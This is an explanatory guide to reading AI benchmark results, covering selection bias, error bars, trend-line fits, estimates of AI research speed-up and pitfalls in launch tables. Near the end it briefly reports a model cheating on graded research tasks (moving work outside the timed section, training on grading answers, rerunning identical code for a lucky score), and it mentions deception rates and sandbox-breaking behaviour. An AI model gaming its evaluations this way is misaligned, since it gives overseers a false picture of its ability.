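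The mirage argument gives good reason to doubt a jump that appears only under exact match, but it doesn't establish that all abilities improve smoothly. A reader can look for a second panel that gives partial credit, enough questions to measure low scores, and several models near the supposed threshold. The exact-match curve may still matter more in practice, for example in payroll software, where a single wrong digit makes the result wrong.

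### Winners are usually lucky

Miller notes that papers often print the highest score in bold without testing whether its lead could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, reanalysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

Picking the highest of several scores also biases the result upward. Suppose a company releases ten equally good models, each with a true score of 70% and an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 74.6% on average. With a hundred models, it would be about 77.5%. If the company retested the top-scoring model on fresh questions, that model's expected score would be 70%.

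Plotting only the record-setting models turns this bias into an apparent trend. The first model is always a record, the second has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. The expected number of records among the ten is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9. The record line would climb by 4.6 points on average, although the models never improved. Leaving out the other seven or so would also hide the low scores that might have made a reader suspicious.

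Luck inflates record scores only when it differs between models, so an easy set of questions that raises every score equally doesn't cause this bias. The bias also shrinks when models improve quickly. If each release were truly 10 points better than the last, almost every model would set a record, and plotting only the records would change the trend little. The bias matters most when successive records differ by less than the error in each score. If companies release more models each year than the year before, luck has more chances to inflate each new record, so selection can change a trend's slope as well as its height.

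Reporting only the best of several training runs, checkpoints or prompts overstates typical performance. The overstatement can be very large for skills that some runs learn and others don't. If 30% of training runs learn a skill, the best of five runs will have it 83% of the time. A plot of best runs would then show the skill appearing in smaller models than a plot of typical runs would.

A reader should ask how many candidates the authors tried, including unpublished ones, and whether they chose the winner on the same questions they used for the plotted score. Asking for the results of models that set no record also helps.

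### Which source of variation was resampled?

Readers can test any bar or band by asking what the analyst varied and what stayed fixed.

| How the analyst made the bar | What varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ran one finished model several times | The model's answers | The questions and the training run |
| Used the standard-error formula or a bootstrap over questions | The questions, and with one attempt at each, also the answers | The training run |
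| Resampled whole groups of questions | The passages, templates or task families | The training run |
| Trained several models from one recipe | The starting parameters, and sometimes the order of the data | The questions and the recipe |
| Resampled the models behind a trend line | Which models the line includes | Each model's score and the formula for the line |

*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs of one model. The paper warns readers not to use these figures to compare models, because every run used the same questions and the choice of questions is the main source of uncertainty. The model was also set to choose its most probable answer each time, so the runs could hardly differ.

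*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a benchmark of 1,000 questions, which gave a sampling error of ±3.4 points, but retraining the model with new seeds moved the score about twice as much. If the two sources of error are independent, their squares add, and the combined range is √(3.4² + 6.8²), or about ±7.6 points. Error bars showing only the sampling error would have been less than half as long.

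Captions often don't contain enough information for this test. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a count in which only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. It also gives examples of unclear error bars. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, prints a plus-or-minus figure that the full leaderboard labels only a "range". An Anthropic caption mentions "bootstrap sampling within problems". Read literally, this means resampling the attempts at each problem while keeping the problems fixed, but the caption doesn't state whether the bar shows one standard error or a 95% interval, which would be almost twice as long.

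A clearly labelled error bar can still leave out an important source of variation. METR's intervals, for example, don't include variation between training runs. The calculation can also be wrong, as it was for the Chinchilla interval.

If the caption doesn't define the error bar, the reader can compare it with the one the standard-error formula gives. Averaging many attempts can make the bar somewhat shorter, but a bar several times shorter probably means that the analyst kept the questions fixed.

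## Straight, broken and curved trend lines for AI progress over time

People often summarize a plot of AI progress by the slope of its trend line, such as points per year or months per doubling. That slope depends on which models the analyst used, whether the line can bend or jump, and what shape it has. The ECI makes this easy to check because Epoch AI publishes the score and release date for every dot.

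### One table, several slopes

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to record-setting models. The first covers 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and rises by 6 points a year. The second covers 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and rises by 14 points a year.

A quick way to check these slopes is to use only the first and last models in each group.

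| First model | Last model | Gain | Years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.19) | GPT-4.5, February 2025 (137.63) | 11.44 | 1.96 | 5.8 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 (136.64) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.48) | 25.84 | 1.74 | 14.9 |
| o1, December 2024 (142.67) | Claude Fable 5 | 19.81 | 1.48 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4 | Claude Fable 5 | 36.29 | 3.24 | 11.2 |

The first two rows suggest that progress became 2.5 times as fast. Starting the second period at o1 instead lowers that to 2.3 times, and a single line from GPT-4 to Fable 5 shows progress at a steady rate.

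A slope based on two models is very sensitive to errors in their scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.78 to 130.06, which is almost as wide as the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The first slope would be 8.6 points a year if GPT-4's score were at the bottom of that interval and 3.9 if it were at the top.

The single line is also too high for the models in the middle. It gives about 140 for June 2024, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that month, scored 130. A least-squares line would spread the errors more evenly, but the middle models would still tend to lie below it. The steady-progress story is therefore the weakest of the three, even though its arithmetic is correct.

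Epoch AI's fitted lines use all the records, so they depend less on any one score. The values published along the lines imply slopes, before rounding, of 6.4 points a year for the non-reasoning line and 14.2 for the reasoning line. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the non-reasoning line was at 132.6 and the reasoning line started at 137.3. The fit therefore has a jump of 4.7 points, equal to almost nine months of progress at the old pace, as well as a change in slope.

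Epoch AI extends the reasoning line to 1 January 2027, where it reaches about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The interval accounts for errors in the scores and for the scatter of records around the line, but not for any change in the line's slope.

By 13 August 2026, the extended line had reached 164.5, while Fable 5 still held the record at 162.48. This difference doesn't necessarily mean progress had slowed, because only 65 days had passed since Fable 5's release, and the earlier gap between o1 and the next record was 104 days. The record also stays flat between releases while the line keeps rising, so the line will often be above the record even if the trend hasn't changed.

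### A bend or a jump

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI used 17 records from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest sum of squared residuals. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

The evidence for a bend was fairly good for so few points. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the bent line beat a single straight line 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the criterion penalised the extra constants. The size and date of the bend were much less certain. The 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

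That entire interval is before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. One likely reason is that the two lines had to meet. A continuous line fits a sudden jump in scores best by starting its steep section early, so the breakpoint may be months before the event that caused the change. Fitting two separate lines avoids this problem, but the analyst then has to decide which models belong to each.

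### Eight curves tested on later data

The earlier analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one and left smooth exponential growth for later work. Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared eight curves. In the formulas below, t is time and the other letters are constants to fit.

| Curve | Formula | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | Constant for each kind, with a possible jump |
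| Segmented fit | One line, or two with a breakpoint | Constant on each side of the breakpoint |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Increases slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Increases by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Increases at a pace set by p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Increases by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

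Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test. Because the second measure is a logarithm, an exponential curve for it means that the time horizon doubles faster and faster.

It prepared each dataset in four ways. Two filled the gaps between records with daily values, one kept only the record-setting models, and one used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records.

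A curve with more constants can always get closer to past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions instead.

1. Fit each curve to the data up to an early cut-off, such as June 2024 for the ECI.
2. Measure how far its predictions are from the results of the next six months.
3. Add one more observation to the fitted data and repeat.
4. Average the errors for each curve.

Epoch AI then checked how stable the ranking was by dropping one model at a time, or a block of days for the daily versions. It counted a curve among the best if the curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

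The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The reasoning split did best across all three, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress roughly two to three times as fast as for non-reasoning models. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

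The split was also made in hindsight. Someone choosing a formula in June 2024 wouldn't have known to put reasoning models on a separate line, so the split's success is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. Epoch AI adds that developers also started using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer over the same few months. The fit shows roughly when the change happened, but not which of these caused it.

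WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training hasn't focused on. The data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

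### How curves can share a past and not a future

A straight line and a curve can be hard to tell apart over the measured period but give very different forecasts. Suppose an index rises by 14.2 points a year for 1.74 years, like Epoch AI's reasoning line. The curve 12t + 1.265t², where t is time in years, matches the line at the start and end of that period and is never more than one point away from it in between. The 90% interval for Fable 5 alone is more than six points wide, so we can't tell the two apart from these scores. Three years after the last data point, however, the curve is 18 points higher than the line.

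An independent Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data found the same problem with real results. It used version 1.1 of the task suite and models up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The analyst estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. A straight line on the ability scale means the time horizon doubles at a constant rate.

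All four curves fitted the data about equally well. Each had an average squared error of 0.067 in its predicted success rates, and they predicted held-out results almost equally well. But their forecasts differed greatly. The levelling-off curve almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three always reach it eventually. For an extreme threshold of 125 years of human work, the straight line gave dates roughly 1.7 years later than an equal mix of the quadratic and the power law.

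A METR researcher replied that the horizon data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of these curves didn't seem likely to fit the earlier trend. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period. The analyst then added the older models and refitted all four curves. The curves still had very similar scores on the held-out test, but the older models created a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

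The disagreement is partly about whether results from old models help with forecasting. They could mislead if the kink marks a lasting change in how developers build models, because they would describe a different process. If the kink is only a slow patch in a longer trend, leaving them out makes the recent pace look more unusual than it is. The analyst prefers the recent data, but the quality of the fits doesn't show which explanation is right.

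### Doubling times depend on the window

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models doubled every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. In the Bayesian reanalysis, a standard straight-line fit to the version 1.1 data gives about four months. Using its single-breakpoint method, Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% around October 2024.

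These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods. The same Epoch AI page has a table of METR's time horizons from the original task suite, and doubling times calculated from the end points of different periods in that table are quite different.

| Window | Horizon at start and end | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (November 2019) to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.04 to 5.4 minutes | 40 | 5.7 months |
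| GPT-4 to o1-preview (September 2024) | 5.4 to 22 minutes | 18 | 8.8 months |
| o1-preview to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025) | 22 to 162 minutes | 14 | 5.0 months |
| o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 22 to 289 minutes | 14 | 3.9 months |

The last two windows end only five days apart, but the doubling time falls from 5.0 to 3.9 months because Opus 4.5 had a much longer horizon, with a wide interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes. Recent progress looks more than twice as fast as in the slow stretch between GPT-4 and o1-preview, but at most about one and a half times as fast as from 2019 to 2023.

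The choice of window strongly affects forecasts. A horizon of 320 minutes, METR's version 1.1 estimate for Opus 4.5, would grow to about 17 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, and to about 57 hours if it doubled every three and a half. *METR Time Horizons* cautions that the faster trend may partly reflect METR's choice of tasks, since AI companies put disproportionate effort into coding. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extended METR trend would predict.

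### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, often called the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a digest of the group's work, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Little data connects the internal and public results, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety and capability report published with the model, Anthropic fitted a two-piece line to the models that set records on this index. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on where Anthropic put the breakpoint. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as the largest source of uncertainty.

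The slopes calculated from Epoch AI's public table depend heavily on the choice of breakpoint. Each slope below uses only its two end points. The first runs from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to the model at the breakpoint, and the second runs from that model to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 13.5 | 18.6 | 1.4 |
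| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 13.5 | 23.2 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 13.8 | 44.3 | 3.2 |

The slope before the breakpoint hardly changes, because it covers more than a year of releases in every row. The slope after Opus 4.7 covers just 54 days and depends almost entirely on Fable 5's score. If the last model is Claude Opus 5, released in July with a score of 161.59, the ratio in the bottom row drops from 3.2 to 1.5. The two end points aren't strictly comparable, because Opus 5 and Fable 5 belong to different product lines, but the ratio isn't a reliable measure of the trend if changing one model can halve it.

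Later models also made the highest estimates look doubtful. On the public index, Opus 4.7 scored only one point more than Opus 4.6, released ten weeks earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports estimates from later system cards of at least 1.5 times for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times for a Haiku model. Adding more unreleased models then raised the figure to about 1.9. All these estimates are near or below the bottom of the Mythos Preview card's range.

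### What METR measured, fitted and judged at Anthropic

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent over eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

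METR analysed benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, including those of unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR dated those models by events such as the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026, so the plot extends further than one based on public releases.

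METR's assessment contains several estimates of the speed-up, which readers could easily confuse.

| Estimate | How METR obtained it |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 | Compared fitted AECI slopes before and after October 2025 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Repeated the analysis with other assumptions |
| 1.4 times | Included models from all developers |
| About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 | Combined the benchmark trend with interviews and internal data |

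The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only errors in the models' scores, not the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the interval would therefore think a speed-up of 1.1 was much less plausible than the whole analysis suggests.

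METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and make the 1.9 an overestimate, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. The slow stretch after GPT-4 has a similar effect on the time-horizon trend.

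The estimate of about 2 is a judgement by most of the METR team. It applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. A trend line can't separate these causes, so the estimate depends on the interviews and internal records.

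Readers can't see much of that evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and list important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

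Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible reason for withholding the causes of the speed-up, but outsiders still can't repeat the full analysis.

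Readers can redraw the points that METR published. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, made several versions of the AECI plot, starting with one that had no trend lines, out of concern that the lines framed the data too strongly. Another version left out the smaller Sonnet models and fit the points quite well with a line that jumped at Mythos Preview and then had a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. When dprkay delayed the change by ten weeks, to allow time for the new model to speed up research, the ratio of the slopes was 1.69.

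METR argues that a jump alone doesn't explain the gain, and dprkay agrees that the slope also changed. They disagree about how much of the gain came from each. If part of it was a one-off jump, that part won't repeat every year, so a forecast based on the full 1.9 would be too high. dprkay thinks METR's figure of about 2 is right for late 2026, but that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 for much of the year.

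### One company's speed-up or everyone's

A trend line through the best models from all companies can also bend because a different company has taken the lead. Shortly after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread started in 2024, that the two best-known breaks come from different companies. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. By this account, each company sped up once, so the overall frontier didn't double its pace twice.

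On this view, Anthropic's trend could have broken because large-scale reinforcement learning, which had already sped up OpenAI, reached Anthropic later, rather than because AI was helping with research. METR judges that causes other than AI's help mattered in late 2025, so this explanation could be partly right, though METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

Adding together the revenue of companies that grow at different rates can create an acceleration. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

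Two companies' combined revenue can curve upwards on a log axis even when each company's own line is straight. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, 222.5 and about 1,429, so it grows 4.1-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.4-fold. A plot of record-setting models can bend in a similar way when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

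Epoch AI's public table can be used to roughly test whether only Anthropic sped up in late 2025. OpenAI's models gained 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, and 21.1 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026. This suggests that OpenAI sped up at about the same time as Anthropic. But if the second period ends with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, the gain is only 14.3 points a year. That is close to OpenAI's earlier pace and fits nostalgebraist's account much better.

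## Reading summary tables, bar charts and headline figures

Most people see AI test results in a launch table, a bar chart or one sentence of a news story. These give one number per model and put the test conditions in a footnote or omit them. Two numbers in the same row may come from different questions, settings or graders, so a reader has to find out where each came from before comparing them.

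### What to find out about a single number

*Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post about model launches, treats a score as the joint result of the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model its task and runs the tools it calls. For any bar or table cell, a reader should look for the answers to these questions:

- How many questions did the test have, and how many times did the model take it? These numbers set the size of the chance error.
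- Does the score count one attempt per question, an average, or the best of several?
- How much effort could the model use, and which tools did it have?
- Did the tested version include the public version's safeguards, and how did the testers score a blocked answer?
- Who ran the test?
- Did the same people rerun the rival models, or copy the rivals' scores from elsewhere?

A benchmark score can depend heavily on how repeated attempts are counted. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a data-analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average score per attempt must be higher, unless it failed every other question all five times. If it failed each of the remaining questions only once, its average would be 92.5%. A table that put this 62.5% beside another model's average of 75% could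 rank the two models in the wrong order.

### The Claude Fable 5.2 launch table

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reprinted the launch results for ten benchmarks, including these six.

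| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% (Mythos 5.2) | 67.6% | 61.0% | – |
| WANDR (web research, relaxed score) | 82.1% | 72.3% | – | – |
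| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 74.2% | 67.7% | 57.2% | – |

Journal du Net describes Fable's coding score as far above that of Opus 5.5, but the lead depends on the effort setting. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Aleinikov (2026) reports that Fable scored 49.1% at the xhigh setting, for $14.19 per task, and 45.7% at the higher max setting, for $44.70. Its lead over Opus was 3.6 points at xhigh and 0.2 at max. Some of that drop may be chance, but publishing only the best result from several settings biases the score upward, just as publishing only the best of several runs would.

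The cybersecurity score belongs to Mythos, which only approved organizations can use. There was a similar gap between the restricted and public models in the previous generation. On a test of command-line work, a table from R&D World (2026) lists scores of 88.0% for the restricted Mythos 5, 84.3% for the public Fable 5 and 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable scored lower than Mythos because its safeguards sometimes handed the task to an older model partway through. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore 4.6 points with Mythos and 0.9 with Fable. R&D World took the GPT-5.5 result from OpenAI's launch materials, where the model ran in OpenAI's own harness, so even the larger lead may not be entirely due to the model.

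Changes to safeguards can also exaggerate progress. Vellum, a software company, notes that Fable 5 scored zero on AutomationBench wherever its safeguards intervened. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 31.4%, up from 17.1%, and part of that gain could come from fewer interventions. Testing without safeguards doesn't fully solve the problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in The Batch, points out that the resulting score describes a model the public can't use. A score with safeguards can go out of date whenever the developer adjusts them.

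A blank cell means a missing score, not a low one. In the full table, 5 of the 20 cells for OpenAI and Google are blank, and 4 of those are Google's. Google's model was ahead on AutomationBench, so a reader can't assume it would have lost in the rows where its score is missing.

The label "relaxed score" means that WANDR also has a stricter scoring rule, under which the numbers would presumably be lower. A benchmark's name may also cover several sets of questions. Digital Applied (2026) reports that on the hard subset of an earlier version of FrontierCode, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%. On the main subset, they scored 46.3% and 25.5%. A headline could accurately state that Fable 5 scored about five times as high as GPT-5.5, based on the hard subset, or less than twice as high, based on the main one. The lead in percentage points was similar on both, at 23.6 and 20.8.

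Rerunning every model under the same conditions removes many of these doubts. On a robotics benchmark, Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with rivals "run on the same harness", according to launch text quoted by thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Scores from two companies' announcements may come from different test conditions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Anthropic's launch, and Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra by 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Adding those 9 points to the 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra in Anthropic's table is unreliable, because the older model may have scored differently in OpenAI's own test. The total of about 77% would put the new Astra ahead of Fable, but if the old Astra scored 65% in OpenAI's test, the new one scored 74% and is slightly behind.

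### "Beats Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost"

The IBTimes UK headline reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. The article under it qualifies this claim. Astra scored 5.5 points higher on one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, on a measure that gives partial credit. OpenAI ran Astra at xhigh effort and compared it with Fable at max. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine where a fallback model had taken over.

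Those nine tasks could change the lead considerably. Suppose Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks and Astra averaged 55.5% on all 122. Astra's lead on the shared tasks could then be anywhere from about 2 points, if it got full marks on the nine extra tasks, to almost 10, if it scored zero on them. OpenAI could settle this by publishing Astra's average on the 113 shared tasks.

The effort settings affect the price comparison more. On FrontierCode, running Fable at max effort cost about three times as much as running it at xhigh, and lowered its score. If the cost ratio were the same on Agents' Last Exam, Astra would cost about 16% as much as Fable at xhigh, compared with 5% as much as Fable at max.

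Independent results support the claim that Astra is much cheaper, but not that it is better overall. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a combined index. Mynavi News reports that Astra scores 62 points on it at $4.00 per task, while Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Fable at 65 points and $26.54. With both models at their highest settings, Astra costs 15% as much as Fable and scores slightly lower. However, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first on a different set of 206 professional tasks, but describes it as bad at software engineering.

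A more accurate headline would be "OpenAI's new model outscores Claude Fable 5.2 on one work test at far lower cost". The article could then give the 5% figure with the two effort settings.

### Ratios in one-sentence claims

Short claims often turn a difference into a ratio, and the choice of ratio affects how large the difference seems. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, and calls this a 10.2% relative increase. The difference is also 8.3 percentage points, or about 150 more vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5 missed 18.7% and Mythos 5.2 missed 10.4%, so a company could truthfully advertise 44% fewer misses. Any of these descriptions is clear if the sentence also gives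 the two original percentages.

Writers report other ratios without saying exactly what they measured. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic says that its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up aspects of drug design by "around 10 times". The post doesn't identify those aspects or explain how the speedup was measured. If a step that took 10% of a project became ten times faster, the whole project would take only 9% less time.

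A claim that a figure is above or below a threshold should include the range around the estimate. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's statement that internal use of Mythos 5.2 does not double the company's rate of AI research progress. The system card estimates that progress on Anthropic's capability index became 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits gave a ratio of at least 2. The estimate doesn't rule out a doubling, but it can't show that AI caused one either, because the index reflects progress from every cause, including extra staff and computing power. The day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

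### The research table in the Claude Mythos Preview card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a table of automated research tasks in which almost every row uses a different kind of number. Readers can use the thresholds to convert scores into the hours Anthropic thinks a skilled person would need to match them.

| Task | What the number is | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
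|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (low-level chip code) | Best speedup | 252× | 190× (427× with an experimental scaffold) | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Time-series forecasting | Error, lower is better | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up language-model training | Average speedup | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | Above 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot | Highest score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | Above 12 = 4 hours |
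| Writing a compiler | Pass rate on complex tests | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |
| Internal suite 2 | Overall score | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The average training speedup describes typical performance. The best kernel speedup and the highest robot score describe the luckiest or most successful attempt, so they tend to rise with the number of attempts, which the table doesn't give. In an example from the same card, Mythos Preview ended another optimization job with about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code in the hope of a better measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median was about 7.58.

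The kernel row also shows how much a scaffold can matter. Mythos Preview achieved more than twice the speedup of Opus 4.6 when both used the standard scaffold, but Opus 4.6 beat that Mythos Preview result when it used the experimental scaffold. The standard results are the right ones to compare because both models had the same scaffold, though the gap between them could be different with another scaffold.

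When a speedup is already large, increasing it further can look impressive but save little time. A training job that originally took 100 minutes would take 2.9 minutes at 34× and 1.9 minutes at the newer model's 51.9×. The newer model's speedup is about 50% larger, but it saves only one more minute.

Anthropic also changed which results count. Mythos Preview cheated in two new ways, once by moving work outside the timed part of a program and once by training a forecasting model on the answers used for grading. Anthropic excluded every attempt that its checks flagged as invalid and had people review the top scores. It then found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text they can take in at once), even those that could handle a million. It reran Opus 4.6 and put the updated scores in the table. This makes the new comparison fairer, but comparing Mythos Preview with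 the Opus 4.6 scores in an older document may give a different gap.

The text around the table slightly overstates the results by claiming that Mythos Preview exceeds the top human thresholds on all the tasks. The compiler score of 77.2% is well below the 90% threshold, and the caption correctly mentions this one exception. Anthropic did not use the table for its safety decision, because recent models had passed nearly all the thresholds and the tasks could no longer show that a model fell short. The table is still useful for comparing models row by row, but averaging the rows would make no sense.

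### Drawing errors and fair simplifications

At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The older o3 model had scored 69.1% and GPT-4o 30.8%, but their bars were the same height. GPT-5 scored 52.8% without extended reasoning, but its bar was taller than o3's. In another chart, which showed how often models deceived users in coding tasks, GPT-5's bar was labeled 50.0% but was shorter than o3's, which was labeled 47.4%.

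OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode a "mega chart screwup" and pointed viewers to the correct charts in the company's blog post, which gave GPT-5 a deception rate of 16.5%. The bug-fixing chart had the right numbers printed on incorrectly drawn bars, while the error in the deception chart was in the printed number. When a bar and its label disagree, neither is safe to use until the reader has found the original table.

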